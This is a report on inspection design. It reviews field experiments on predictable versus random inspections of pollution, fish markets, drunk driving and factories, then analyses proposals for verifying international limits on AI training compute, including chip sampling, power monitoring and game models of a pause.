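Researchers have randomly assigned village road projects, police stations, fish markets and factories to different inspection regimes, which they cannot do with states. Because inspectors see only what happens during their visits, researchers have measured violations using satellites, mystery shoppers, accident records and independent engineers. The results test whether, as the models assume, inspectees learn the schedule, move violations to where nobody is looking, and are penalized when caught.

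### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in the air and penalizes counties that exceed them. Most monitors collect the particles on filters, which staff have to fetch and analyse. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $41,000 a year if it measured every day and $21,000 if it measured every sixth day. Many sites therefore measure every sixth day, and the EPA publishes the dates before the year begins.

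Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to measure particle pollution on the five days in six without monitoring. The main sample covers 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Counties are told the monitoring dates, so the study tests whether inspectees act on a schedule they know. The table shows how much more pollution the satellite recorded on unmonitored days. Zou also compared the same calendar days at sites without a six-day or three-day schedule in force.

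| Type of site | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Measures every sixth day | 1.6% |
| Measures every third day | Under 0.3%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Measures every day | None found |
| Mostly every sixth day, for pollutants with no legal standard | None found |
| Formerly every sixth day, now closed | None found |

The average gap was small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But it exceeded 7% in counties where the previous month's particle level had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and it vanished where the air had been clean. If ground-level pollution follows the satellite readings, a county with a lasting 7% gap could record an average of 15 when its true average was about 15.9.

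Zou found little sign that polluters made up for cleaner air on monitored days by polluting more on other days. When a monitor closed, pollution rose on its former measuring days and hardly changed on the rest. Counties seem to have suppressed pollution briefly when a bad reading would have hurt them.

Local governments probably helped through the timing of their public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy on days with bad air. Among 6,232 such warnings between 2004 and 2013, Zou found that a warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a day when monitors were measuring, which amounts to roughly 100 warnings timed to fall on those days.

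Fixed dates should work worst here, because an inspector who measures low emissions from a factory on Tuesday learns nothing about Wednesday. A random schedule is the obvious remedy, but staff need notice to prepare the filters, and local governments might leak dates drawn a year ahead to local polluters. Measuring every third day removed most of the gap, although Zou still found a response at some of these sites far from a daily monitor. The EPA's inspector general has also examined the problem, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams' summary of the report, *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*.

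### Fish sellers who learned the inspectors' habits

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake each September, when the fish reproduce. In 2015 the national fisheries service let researchers decide which markets its inspectors would visit and when. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports the results for 106 circuits, groups of sellers who move together between neighbourhood markets on set days of the week. Inspectors visited 83 of the circuits, 39 on a regular timetable and 44 on days that the researchers changed from week to week without changing the number of visits. A seller caught with fresh hake faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings, and lost the fish.

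Mystery shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls and tried to buy hake. Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling it by 19 percentage points relative to circuits without inspections. The estimated reduction from predictable inspections was 6 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two is statistically significant (p = 0.036). This is direct evidence that inspectees learn a schedule and that hiding it helps, although unpredictable visits cost more because inspectors had to be on call for longer.

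Sellers also seem to have moved their sales. In the second half of the month, the same seller was more likely to offer hake in markets and on weekdays that inspectors had not visited. This evidence is weaker because the fisheries service chose which market to visit within each circuit, partly for convenience.

Other sellers stayed where they were but hid the hake in a cooler, or put it on ice and claimed that it was frozen stock from August. Inspectors tended to let supposedly frozen fish pass, even though the ban covered it too. Many of the sellers who claimed this told the mystery shoppers that the fish was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these tricks. In markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected circuit, the shoppers found neither trick.

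Counting only fresh hake on open display would have overstated the effect of the inspections. In circuits with inspections but no publicity campaign, the inspections reduced visible sales by 18 percentage points and all sales by 13, though the reduction in all sales is not statistically significant.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also compared one inspection a week with two. Sales fell by 16 points with one and by only 7 with two. They suggest that frequent visits taught sellers faster how to deceive the inspectors. This could in principle make two visits less effective than one. For example, if a single visit exposes a seller 60% of the time, but sellers visited twice learn to hide so well that each visit exposes them only 30% of the time, the weekly chance of detection falls from 60% to 51%. But the difference in sales between the two schedules could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.28),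 so the experiment is poor evidence for inspecting less.

A publicity campaign that asked shoppers not to buy hake in September reduced sales by about 13 percentage points, though with a wide margin of error. The campaign deters violations by lowering the gain from them rather than by raising the expected penalty. Sellers did not hide or freeze fish where the campaign ran without inspections, and the government later expanded it.

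### Drunk drivers and the roads without police

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan had hardly ever checked drivers for alcohol before they took part in an experiment in 2010 and 2011. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 223 police stations to three groups (*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, 2024). At 75 stations, officers set up checkpoints at the best spot for catching drunk drivers, on the best day of the week. At 72 others, they rotated among the three best spots on random days, and the remaining 76 had no crackdown. Checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 in the evening, one to three times a week, for one to three months.

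During the crackdown and the 90 days after it, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% across all the stations with checkpoints. (The paper's abstract gives these figures for rotating checkpoints alone, but its analysis gives them for both kinds together.) With rotating checkpoints, accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%, though the figure for deaths is less certain. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints is significant for accidents but not for deaths.

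At fixed checkpoints, the number of drunk drivers caught per night fell by about 0.1 with each week of the crackdown, against an overall average of about 1.3. At rotating checkpoints it barely changed. Accidents did not fall with the fixed checkpoints, as they should have if drivers were staying sober. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that drivers learned where the police were and took another road. Since rotating checkpoints varied both the place and the day, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

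It is less clear which road the drivers took. After the crackdown, police were to hold one last checkpoint at every station's second-best spot, but only about 60% of the stations did so. At stations where the crackdown checkpoints had always been at the best spot, officers caught 32% fewer drunk drivers at the second-best spot than officers at stations without a crackdown. This estimate is imprecise, but it does not suggest that drivers had moved there. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of how drivers learn, and its estimates suggest that they moved to the third-best road. In the model, drivers who had not yet met police on the second or third road put the chance of a checkpoint there during a crackdown at about 12% and 6%, respectively. A checkpoint on the best road therefore deterred them from using the second road as well, but they were soon willing to try the third.

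Earlier research is mixed on whether patrols displace crime. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study in Bogotá that found signs of property crime moving away from streets with extra patrols, but little movement of violent crime. In some other cities, crime also fell in the areas next to the patrols.

Using the fitted model, they calculated the best use of 20 checkpoints per station:

- If drivers start with the beliefs they had in Rajasthan, the police should spread the checkpoints over 100 days and hold 40% of them on the best road. Drunk driving then falls by 67%, or by 72% with a slightly longer campaign if the police announce its start.
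- If drivers already know the police strategy, a 20-day campaign with 90% of the checkpoints on the best road reduces drunk driving by 97%. The other roads still need some checkpoints, because drivers would otherwise switch to them.

The second case is close to a security game, but these are simulations, and nobody has tried the strategies on real drivers.

The experiment also shows how hard it can be for an inspector to keep a commitment. The police held only 63% of the scheduled checkpoints, and stations assigned three a week held a smaller share of theirs than the other stations did.

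### Raising the chance of an inspection

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, changed the probability of inspection, whereas the Chilean and Indian experiments mostly changed how inspectors spread their visits. The study covered road projects in 608 villages in East and Central Java, Indonesia, according to the research network J-PAL. The government normally audited 4% of such projects, and Olken raised this to 100% in some villages. Independent engineers then estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken counted the difference from the official cost as missing money.

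Guaranteeing that a project would be audited reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves had little effect on average. The reduction suggests that the people running the projects expected an audit to have consequences, so the experiment is also an indirect test of whether detection leads to a penalty.

On average, each increase of 12 percentage points in audit probability saved about one percentage point of spending. But the experiment tested only two audit rates, so it cannot show where the deterrence threshold lies. An audit rate of 30% might have achieved most of the saving or almost none of it. The experiment also provides no evidence about random schedules, because an inspectee who is certain to be audited has nothing to guess.

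California's safety authority chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) reported in testimony to Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to sales, credit ratings, employment or the firms' survival.

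This study measures the effect of an inspection after it has taken place, not the deterrent effect of random inspection, because both groups were eligible for the draw. The inspectors may have pointed out dangers that managers had overlooked, or the visit may have made managers expect a penalty if they did nothing. If the possibility of a visit had already made every eligible workplace safer, the comparison would not have detected that improvement.

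### Where inspectors chose better than chance

The strongest evidence against random inspection comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the state's environmental regulator that doubled the rate of inspection for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing the targets itself, and compliance improved only slightly.

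The extra inspections did uncover violations. Duflo and colleagues report that the regulator cited these factories for violations about twice as often, but was no more likely to penalize them. It often reserved penalties for extreme polluters, so for most factories detection did not lead to a penalty.

More visits could not make up for this. Suppose the penalty is four times the gain, so the deterrence threshold is a 20% chance of being penalized. If the regulator penalizes 60% of the extreme violations it finds, it can deter them with an inspection probability of 33%. If it penalizes 5% of the moderate ones, even constant inspection gives only a 5% chance of a penalty, which is too low to deter moderate polluters.

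The regulator's own inspections went mainly to factories where a penalty was likely. Half of all factories received less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own inspections did. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a factory about half as much as a normal inspection.

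The experiment changed both the number of inspections and the way of choosing targets. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues modeled a regulator that receives a rough signal of each factory's pollution. In their simulations, inspecting factories that the regulator chooses reduces pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. That figure depends on the model, though the model's key quantities came from the experiment.

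The regulator's information was still poor, but even an imperfect signal can produce a threefold advantage. Suppose that 10 factories in 100 are very dirty, and that a visit removes nine units of pollution at a very dirty factory and one unit at any other. A random visit then removes 1.8 units on average. A regulator that made 55% of its visits to the very dirty factories and 45% to the others would remove 5.4 units per visit, three times as much.

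The extra inspections in Gujarat were assigned without regard to what the regulator knew about each factory, much like the equal-coverage plan that did worst in the example with three sites. The experiment did not test a lottery weighted, as in a security game, towards the factories the regulator suspected most, so its result conflicts with the theory less than it may seem to.

Discretion should beat an equal lottery when inspectors have information that the inspectee cannot easily falsify, and when only some violations will lead to a penalty. An old furnace is hard to disguise, but a factory may be able to clean its chimney before an official drives past, just as a smuggler can use an ordinary-looking container. Inspectors may also choose or spare targets for personal reasons. J-PAL's summary of the Gujarat trial describes this as a conflict between rules, which stop regulators from following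 personal goals, and the flexibility regulators need when they cannot penalize every violator.

A regulator can get some of the benefits of both targeted and random inspection by choosing most targets itself and drawing the rest at random. The random visits keep every factory at some risk of inspection. They also let the regulator estimate how many of the factories it doesn't suspect are dirty, which it can't learn by visiting only suspicious ones.

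### Inspectees with resources of their own

Local governments are the closest thing in this evidence to a large, well-resourced inspectee, and some appear to have interfered with the measurements. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether American air monitors shut down more often on days when the local government had issued a pollution alert. At one Jersey City monitor that was already under suspicion, the sampling rate was 33% lower on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Such a pattern is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that anyone switched off a particular monitor on purpose.

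A 2026 conference paper, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, studies Chinese cities whose air monitors are run by outside firms. Some cities also signed contracts with the firm that ran their monitors, and air pollution dropped around the time of signing. The title indicates that the paper attributes this drop to capture of the monitors. An inspectee that can do business with its inspector may not need to learn the inspection schedule or move the violation.

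Large inspectees should also learn faster than the drivers in Rajasthan, who found out about checkpoints mainly by coming across them. A state or a large firm can log every visit to all its sites and have analysts look for patterns. The benefit of unpredictable visits in Chile is therefore more likely to understate than overstate their benefit against such inspectees.

Whether a large inspectee can move a violation depends on what the violation requires. In Zou's data, large pollution gaps were more common in counties with many makers of wood products, which run at about 60% of capacity and can easily put off some work for a day. Coal power stations often run around the clock, and stopping one for a measuring day would be expensive. A firm with dozens of sites may be able to move a small operation overnight, but not an operation that needs special equipment and must run for months without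 a break.

The evidence on penalties applies least well to inspections of states. Police in Rajasthan could impound a drunk driver's vehicle on the spot, and a court then usually imposed a fine of about $50. A state's penalty depends on other governments, so Gujarat's regulator, which cited many factories but penalized few, is a closer comparison.

The sizes of the effects do not apply to small treaties either. Reducing illegal sales by 19 percentage points helps a fisheries service because every stall that stops selling saves some fish, but in a treaty with five members, a single violation may defeat the purpose. No one could measure such an effect in that treaty, because if inspections lowered each member's chance of violating from 40% to 21%, the expected number of violators would fall from two to about one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

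Daily monitoring is more affordable when there are few inspectees. The EPA's daily monitors left no unwatched days to exploit and cost about twice as much per site as those that measured every sixth day. Over hundreds of sites that adds up to about $12 million a year, but an inspector with five sites might well pay double to avoid keeping a schedule secret.

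## Proposals for inspecting AI computing, 2023 to 2026

An agreement to limit advanced AI would also have few inspectees. Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months, and few organizations have that many. The chips need buildings, electricity and cooling that are hard to hide. Daley adds that a large training run can produce evidence before the model is complete, so inspectors might discover a violation while other governments can still respond.

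Several proposals measure a training run by its total arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Governments could ban runs above a limit, or only require developers to declare them in advance. Daley considers a declaration rule between the United States and China, which would let both keep developing AI while reducing the risk of surprise. A country that expected a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to accept even this rule.

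The proposed limits on training runs differ by a factor of 1,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two other proposals set it at 10²⁷.

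The next table shows how long a violator would need to reach each limit. We measure computing capacity in Nvidia H100 chips and assume that each one performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Limit | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 790 years | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days |

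Inspectors need to worry about clusters of roughly 100,000 chips under the highest limit, but 1,000 chips are enough to violate the lowest within a month. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computing as their limit allows.

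### Inspection rights in December 2026

No government has published an international agreement that lets foreign inspectors into an AI data center. In September, the United States and China announced talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Their presidents discussed AI again in November, but neither country has published terms for inspection.

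In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These commitments are voluntary, and an auditor that depends on the company for its contract is in a weaker position than an inspector with a legal right of entry. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline.

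American cloud companies are not required to verify who their customers are or to tell the government, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*. A customer could also split a large training run into smaller jobs to stay below a reporting threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* concludes that cloud companies could probably detect this. But detection does little to deter customers when the companies don't have to report what they find.

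The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, still recommends a fully verifiable data center, along with ways for intelligence agencies to monitor another country's AI computing without its cooperation.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors start by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. This requires access but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, partly because few companies make advanced chips or the equipment to produce them.

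The operator would keep a register of its computing jobs so that inspectors could check what the chips have been doing, which a count of them does not show. Inspectors would rerun parts of some jobs in a data center that both sides trust and check that the results match. Yonadav Shavit proposed rerunning declared work in this way in 2023. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

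The share of chip time that can safely go unexplained depends on the limit on the size of a run. In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 690,000 of them. If that is the limit, the operator must account for more than 90% of the chips' time. Even 2% left unexplained every month adds up to a prohibited run in about five months, or in four years if the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP.

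Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of verification to be difficult because re-running jobs requires computers that two rival governments both trust. One alternative they favour is restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry answers to users' questions, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together.

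### Continuous monitoring, visits and suspicion

Most of the detailed proposals rely on continuous monitoring more than on visits. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, would have the parties inspect all the relevant hardware together and then monitor it continuously. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six independent layers of verification:

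- security features in the chips themselves
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have ongoing physical access to the chips, and rely on them less as tamper-resistant monitoring improves. Ongoing access has a Cold War precedent. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

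Many of these plans also allow visits on suspicion, usually called challenge inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and find on-site inspectors in seven and challenge inspections in six. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, combine audits of major data centers with a right to request an inspection of any facility suspected of exceeding the limit. They take the idea from the chemical weapons treaty.

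Random inspection is much less prominent. The summaries of the reports by Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues give neither a number of visits a year nor a probability of inspection. Leaving these out makes some sense for data centers under constant watch, where the inspectee cannot wait for the inspector to leave. But the inspectee can still tamper with the monitoring equipment or use chips the inspectors do not know about.

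The equipment for monitoring AI computing is not ready yet. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-center computing today, but could after five years of serious work. Baker and colleagues expect inspectees to be able to evade monitoring devices until researchers have made substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), by contrast, classes periodic and surprise inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and leave the time between visits unmonitored. It also cites a finding that the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with continuous monitoring for active deception, are not yet feasible.

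A power meter may be one of the simpler devices for inspecting AI computing. When chips train a model together, they repeat the same cycle of work, which gives the data center's power use a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for tracking this rhythm and tests it on simulated data. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs with a false alarm probability of 1%.

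Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding training from the meter. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle worked. At its strongest, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs over a whole day, with a false alarm probability of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. At that rate, a 29-day run would take 56 to 106 days, giving the inspector more days to detect it.

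An inspector that made one such test a day at each of 100 honestly run data centers would still raise about 37 false alarms a year. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on a real data center operated by a government.

### Chips that nobody has declared

A meter can only monitor a data center that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips inside the monitored system, and finding chips already outside it. They argue that as the limit falls, finding hidden chips becomes impossible before the other two tasks do.

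They reason that the other two tasks each have a last resort, though neither measure would find a hidden cluster. If inspectors cannot tell what monitored chips are doing, the authorities can switch the chips off. If inspectors cannot track new chips, the authorities can halt production, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and the Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines.

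A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually fits in a small building, where its cooling towers or large chillers look out of place. In one test, a program for finding data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A cluster of 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Small clusters are also hard to find in electricity records, because the container's load of about 100 kilowatts is typical of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

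According to the table of running times, a cluster too small for satellites to recognize would need at least eight years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, while a cluster of 1,000 chips would need a month to exceed a limit of 10²⁴.

Sales records help investigators trace chips regardless of the size of the building that holds them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. They expect investigators to be able to trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, still enough for a thousand clusters of 1,000 chips.

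These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide clusters. If an inspectee does try to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be hard to conceal. They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study using public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller clusters.

MIRI's draft treaty sets a very low threshold for registration. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, but a hundred groups of 16 could do it in 18 days if the connections between them caused no delay. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, identifies this kind of distributed training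 as a threat that the draft did not sufficiently address. Harack and colleagues assume that distributed training will become nearly as efficient as training in one place, and that governments will therefore have to inspect small data centers too.

### A pause as an inspection game

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how much monitoring a pause between two AI powers would need. One test case is Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In Plan A, the United States and China make an agreement in 2029, stop developing more capable AI in 2035 and start again in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

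In the game, one country, the leader, proposes a level of monitoring, and the other, the follower, accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to pause its programme or secretly continue it. A secret programme is discovered at random, at a constant rate. If it is discovered in time, the other country can restart its own.

In Gan's example, each country's payoff before the cost of monitoring is as follows.

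| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Continues secretly and is not caught in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both continue | 1.0 |
| Pauses while the other continues | 0.6 |

A country that violates the agreement undetected gains 0.7 compared with complying. If it is detected, it loses 1.5, because the agreement collapses and both countries race. The deterrence threshold is therefore 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32%. This penalty does not require other governments to impose sanctions. The threat to restart is credible because a country that discovers a violation gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting.

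Monitoring must have a 32% chance of discovering a secret programme before the follower catches up with the paused leader, which takes 12 months at the start of the pause. Monitoring that would take 31 months on average to discover the programme meets this requirement. It uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains from the agreement.

But the number of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme started later would catch up sooner. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Once it is below 6.9 months, deterrence costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In the example this happens after 18.9 months, well before Plan A's five-year pause ends. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it would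 catch up in 4.4 months, which is also too soon for an affordable level of monitoring to deter it.

Monitoring that is just enough to deter secret programmes gives little assurance, because a programme that started anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country would be willing to pay for. A government may accept a 32% chance of detection if it trusts the other side's calculations, but it will want a higher chance if it is unsure of them.

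Gan does not present the payoffs or monitoring cost as estimates, so the dates illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how long a real pause would last. The model also has no false alarms, and racing remains an equilibrium even when the agreement is affordable.

### Why challenge inspections go unused

A challenge inspection takes place only if a government is willing to accuse another of a violation. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, governments have tended not to request such inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. The problem would be worse under an AI agreement, because the two most important inspectees are themselves great powers.

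One proposal is for unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This would commit the inspector in advance, as announcing the odds of inspection does in Maschler's model. The parties would have to agree on an alarm level, and therefore on how many honest data centers to disturb. Choosing data centers at random would also avoid accusations, because being selected would not be evidence of guilt.

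The proposal draws on a database at Uppsala University of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international organization supplied the inspectors 47% of the time. Organizations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other did.

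Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate for a treaty with many members. Its main source of information would be a monitoring network that used data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit when the network detected something unusual or a member asked, and would make routine visits to the largest facilities. Recruiting inspectors may be hard because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

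Governments have not always inspected the most dangerous weapons most strictly. Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100 in *Trust but Quantify*. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The exact scores depend on weights the researchers chose. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to political conditions. The American and Soviet governments had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

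They expect deep access to AI systems and training data to be much harder to obtain than reports and inspections triggered by set events.

### What inspection gives away

Inspectors who check how a data center has used its chips may also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities work for the military. Inspections may expose company secrets too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. It recommends inspecting only the largest clusters. That would reveal less, but it would leave out the small clusters that are hardest to find by other means.

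Better monitoring can leave less room for an agreement. Daley argues that the same analysis that detects a prohibited training run can extract secrets from data that seemed harmless when the inspectee agreed to share it. A government that fears this will share less data. The other side is then less sure of compliance and asks for more access, which increases the first government's fear.

Gan's example can illustrate the point if the value of exposed secrets is added to its monitoring cost, which counts only resources. Suppose monitoring costs each country 0.86 and each values the secrets it exposes at 0.5. The total is 1.36, less than the 1.5 that each gains from the agreement. Now suppose better analysis halves the monitoring cost to 0.43 but raises the value of the exposed secrets to 1.1. The total is now 1.53, more than the gain of 1.5, so both countries do better without the agreement.

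Harack and colleagues propose a scheme meant to provide evidence of compliance without revealing secrets. The inspectee's computers produce a digital fingerprint of all their data and code. The inspectee later supplies the originals to a neutral data center that both sides have built and checked, where the fingerprints show whether the originals are genuine. The inspector's tests run on the originals there, and only the results leave the data center, so neither side sees the other's material.

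Daley would require any such system to let the inspectee verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He considers it still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state. He suggests that governments, companies and independent scientists start testing candidate systems together before negotiations begin, as seismologists did for the nuclear test ban. The seismologists took two decades, and Daley doubts that there will be that much time for AI.

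## How often and how widely to sample AI facilities

Most proposals for inspecting AI data centers don't specify how many chips the inspectors would check. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives a rule for choosing that number. The inspector keeps a list of all of an owner's AI chips, picks some at random, and checks their logs for traces of a prohibited training run.

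### One chip, many chips, many rounds

Suppose that a run takes H operations and lasts T days, and that each chip performs *a* operations a day. (The letter *a* no longer stands for the inspector's loss.) The run then needs at least H/(aT) chips. If the owner has C chips, one drawn at random belongs to the run with probability

φ = H/(aTC).

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Shavit assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second without a break. At that rate, a 60-day run of Grok 4's size would need about 96,000 chips, or 5.5% of OpenAI's fleet, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period would need 1.1%. The assumption is cautious, because at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the rate used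 in the earlier table of running times, both shares would be two and a half times as large.

A chip from the run is evidence only if it holds a record of it. Let w be the probability that it does. One check then finds the run with probability φw, and s independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − φw)ˢ. If the inspector draws s new chips in each of k rounds during the run, the detection probability is

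P = 1 − (1 − φw)ˢᵏ.

Shavit's appendix reaches the same result but contains a misprint. It gives the detection probability over k rounds as (1 − pₙ)ᵏ, where pₙ is the chance that one round misses the run. That is the chance that *every* round finds the run, so it falls as rounds are added. The correct expression is 1 − pₙᵏ. If each round misses half the time, the correct expression gives 87.5% for three rounds, while the printed one gives 12.5%. The appendix's next formula and the paper's table of sample sizes are correct.

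If w is 95%, inspectors need 43 checks over the 60 days to have a 90% chance of detecting the run of Grok 4's size, and 218 to have the same chance of detecting the run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

An inspectee could use fewer chips for longer. Each check is then less likely to find the run, but more checks take place before it ends. Shavit finds that making a run up to a hundred times longer lowers the detection probability by less than 5%. When φ is small, the number of checks a year needed for 90% detection does not depend on T at all. It is about

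2.3 × 365aC/(wH),

which is proportional to the fleet's yearly output divided by the size of the run.

The same formula also applies to the whole world. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing, which implies a world total of 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents. Detecting a run of 10²⁶ FLOP anywhere would then take roughly 9,000 to 13,000 checks a year. Shavit expects an inspector to manage at least 1,000 checks a year, so about a dozen inspectors would be enough. Lowering the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP would require about a hundred inspectors, and lowering it to 10²⁴ would require about a thousand. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

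Inspectors could not save much work by checking only the best-known companies, because the five best-equipped developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. The work will also grow, because new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the total stock grows as fast, the number of checks a fixed limit requires will double at the same rate.

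### What the chips must record

An inspector who opens a server cannot see what its chips were computing last month, so Shavit's rule depends on firmware, the chip's built-in control software, which saves a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory at random moments. If the firmware saves one every ten days on average, a chip that works on a run for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding at least one fingerprint. The moments must be random because an operator who knew them could load a different model just beforehand.

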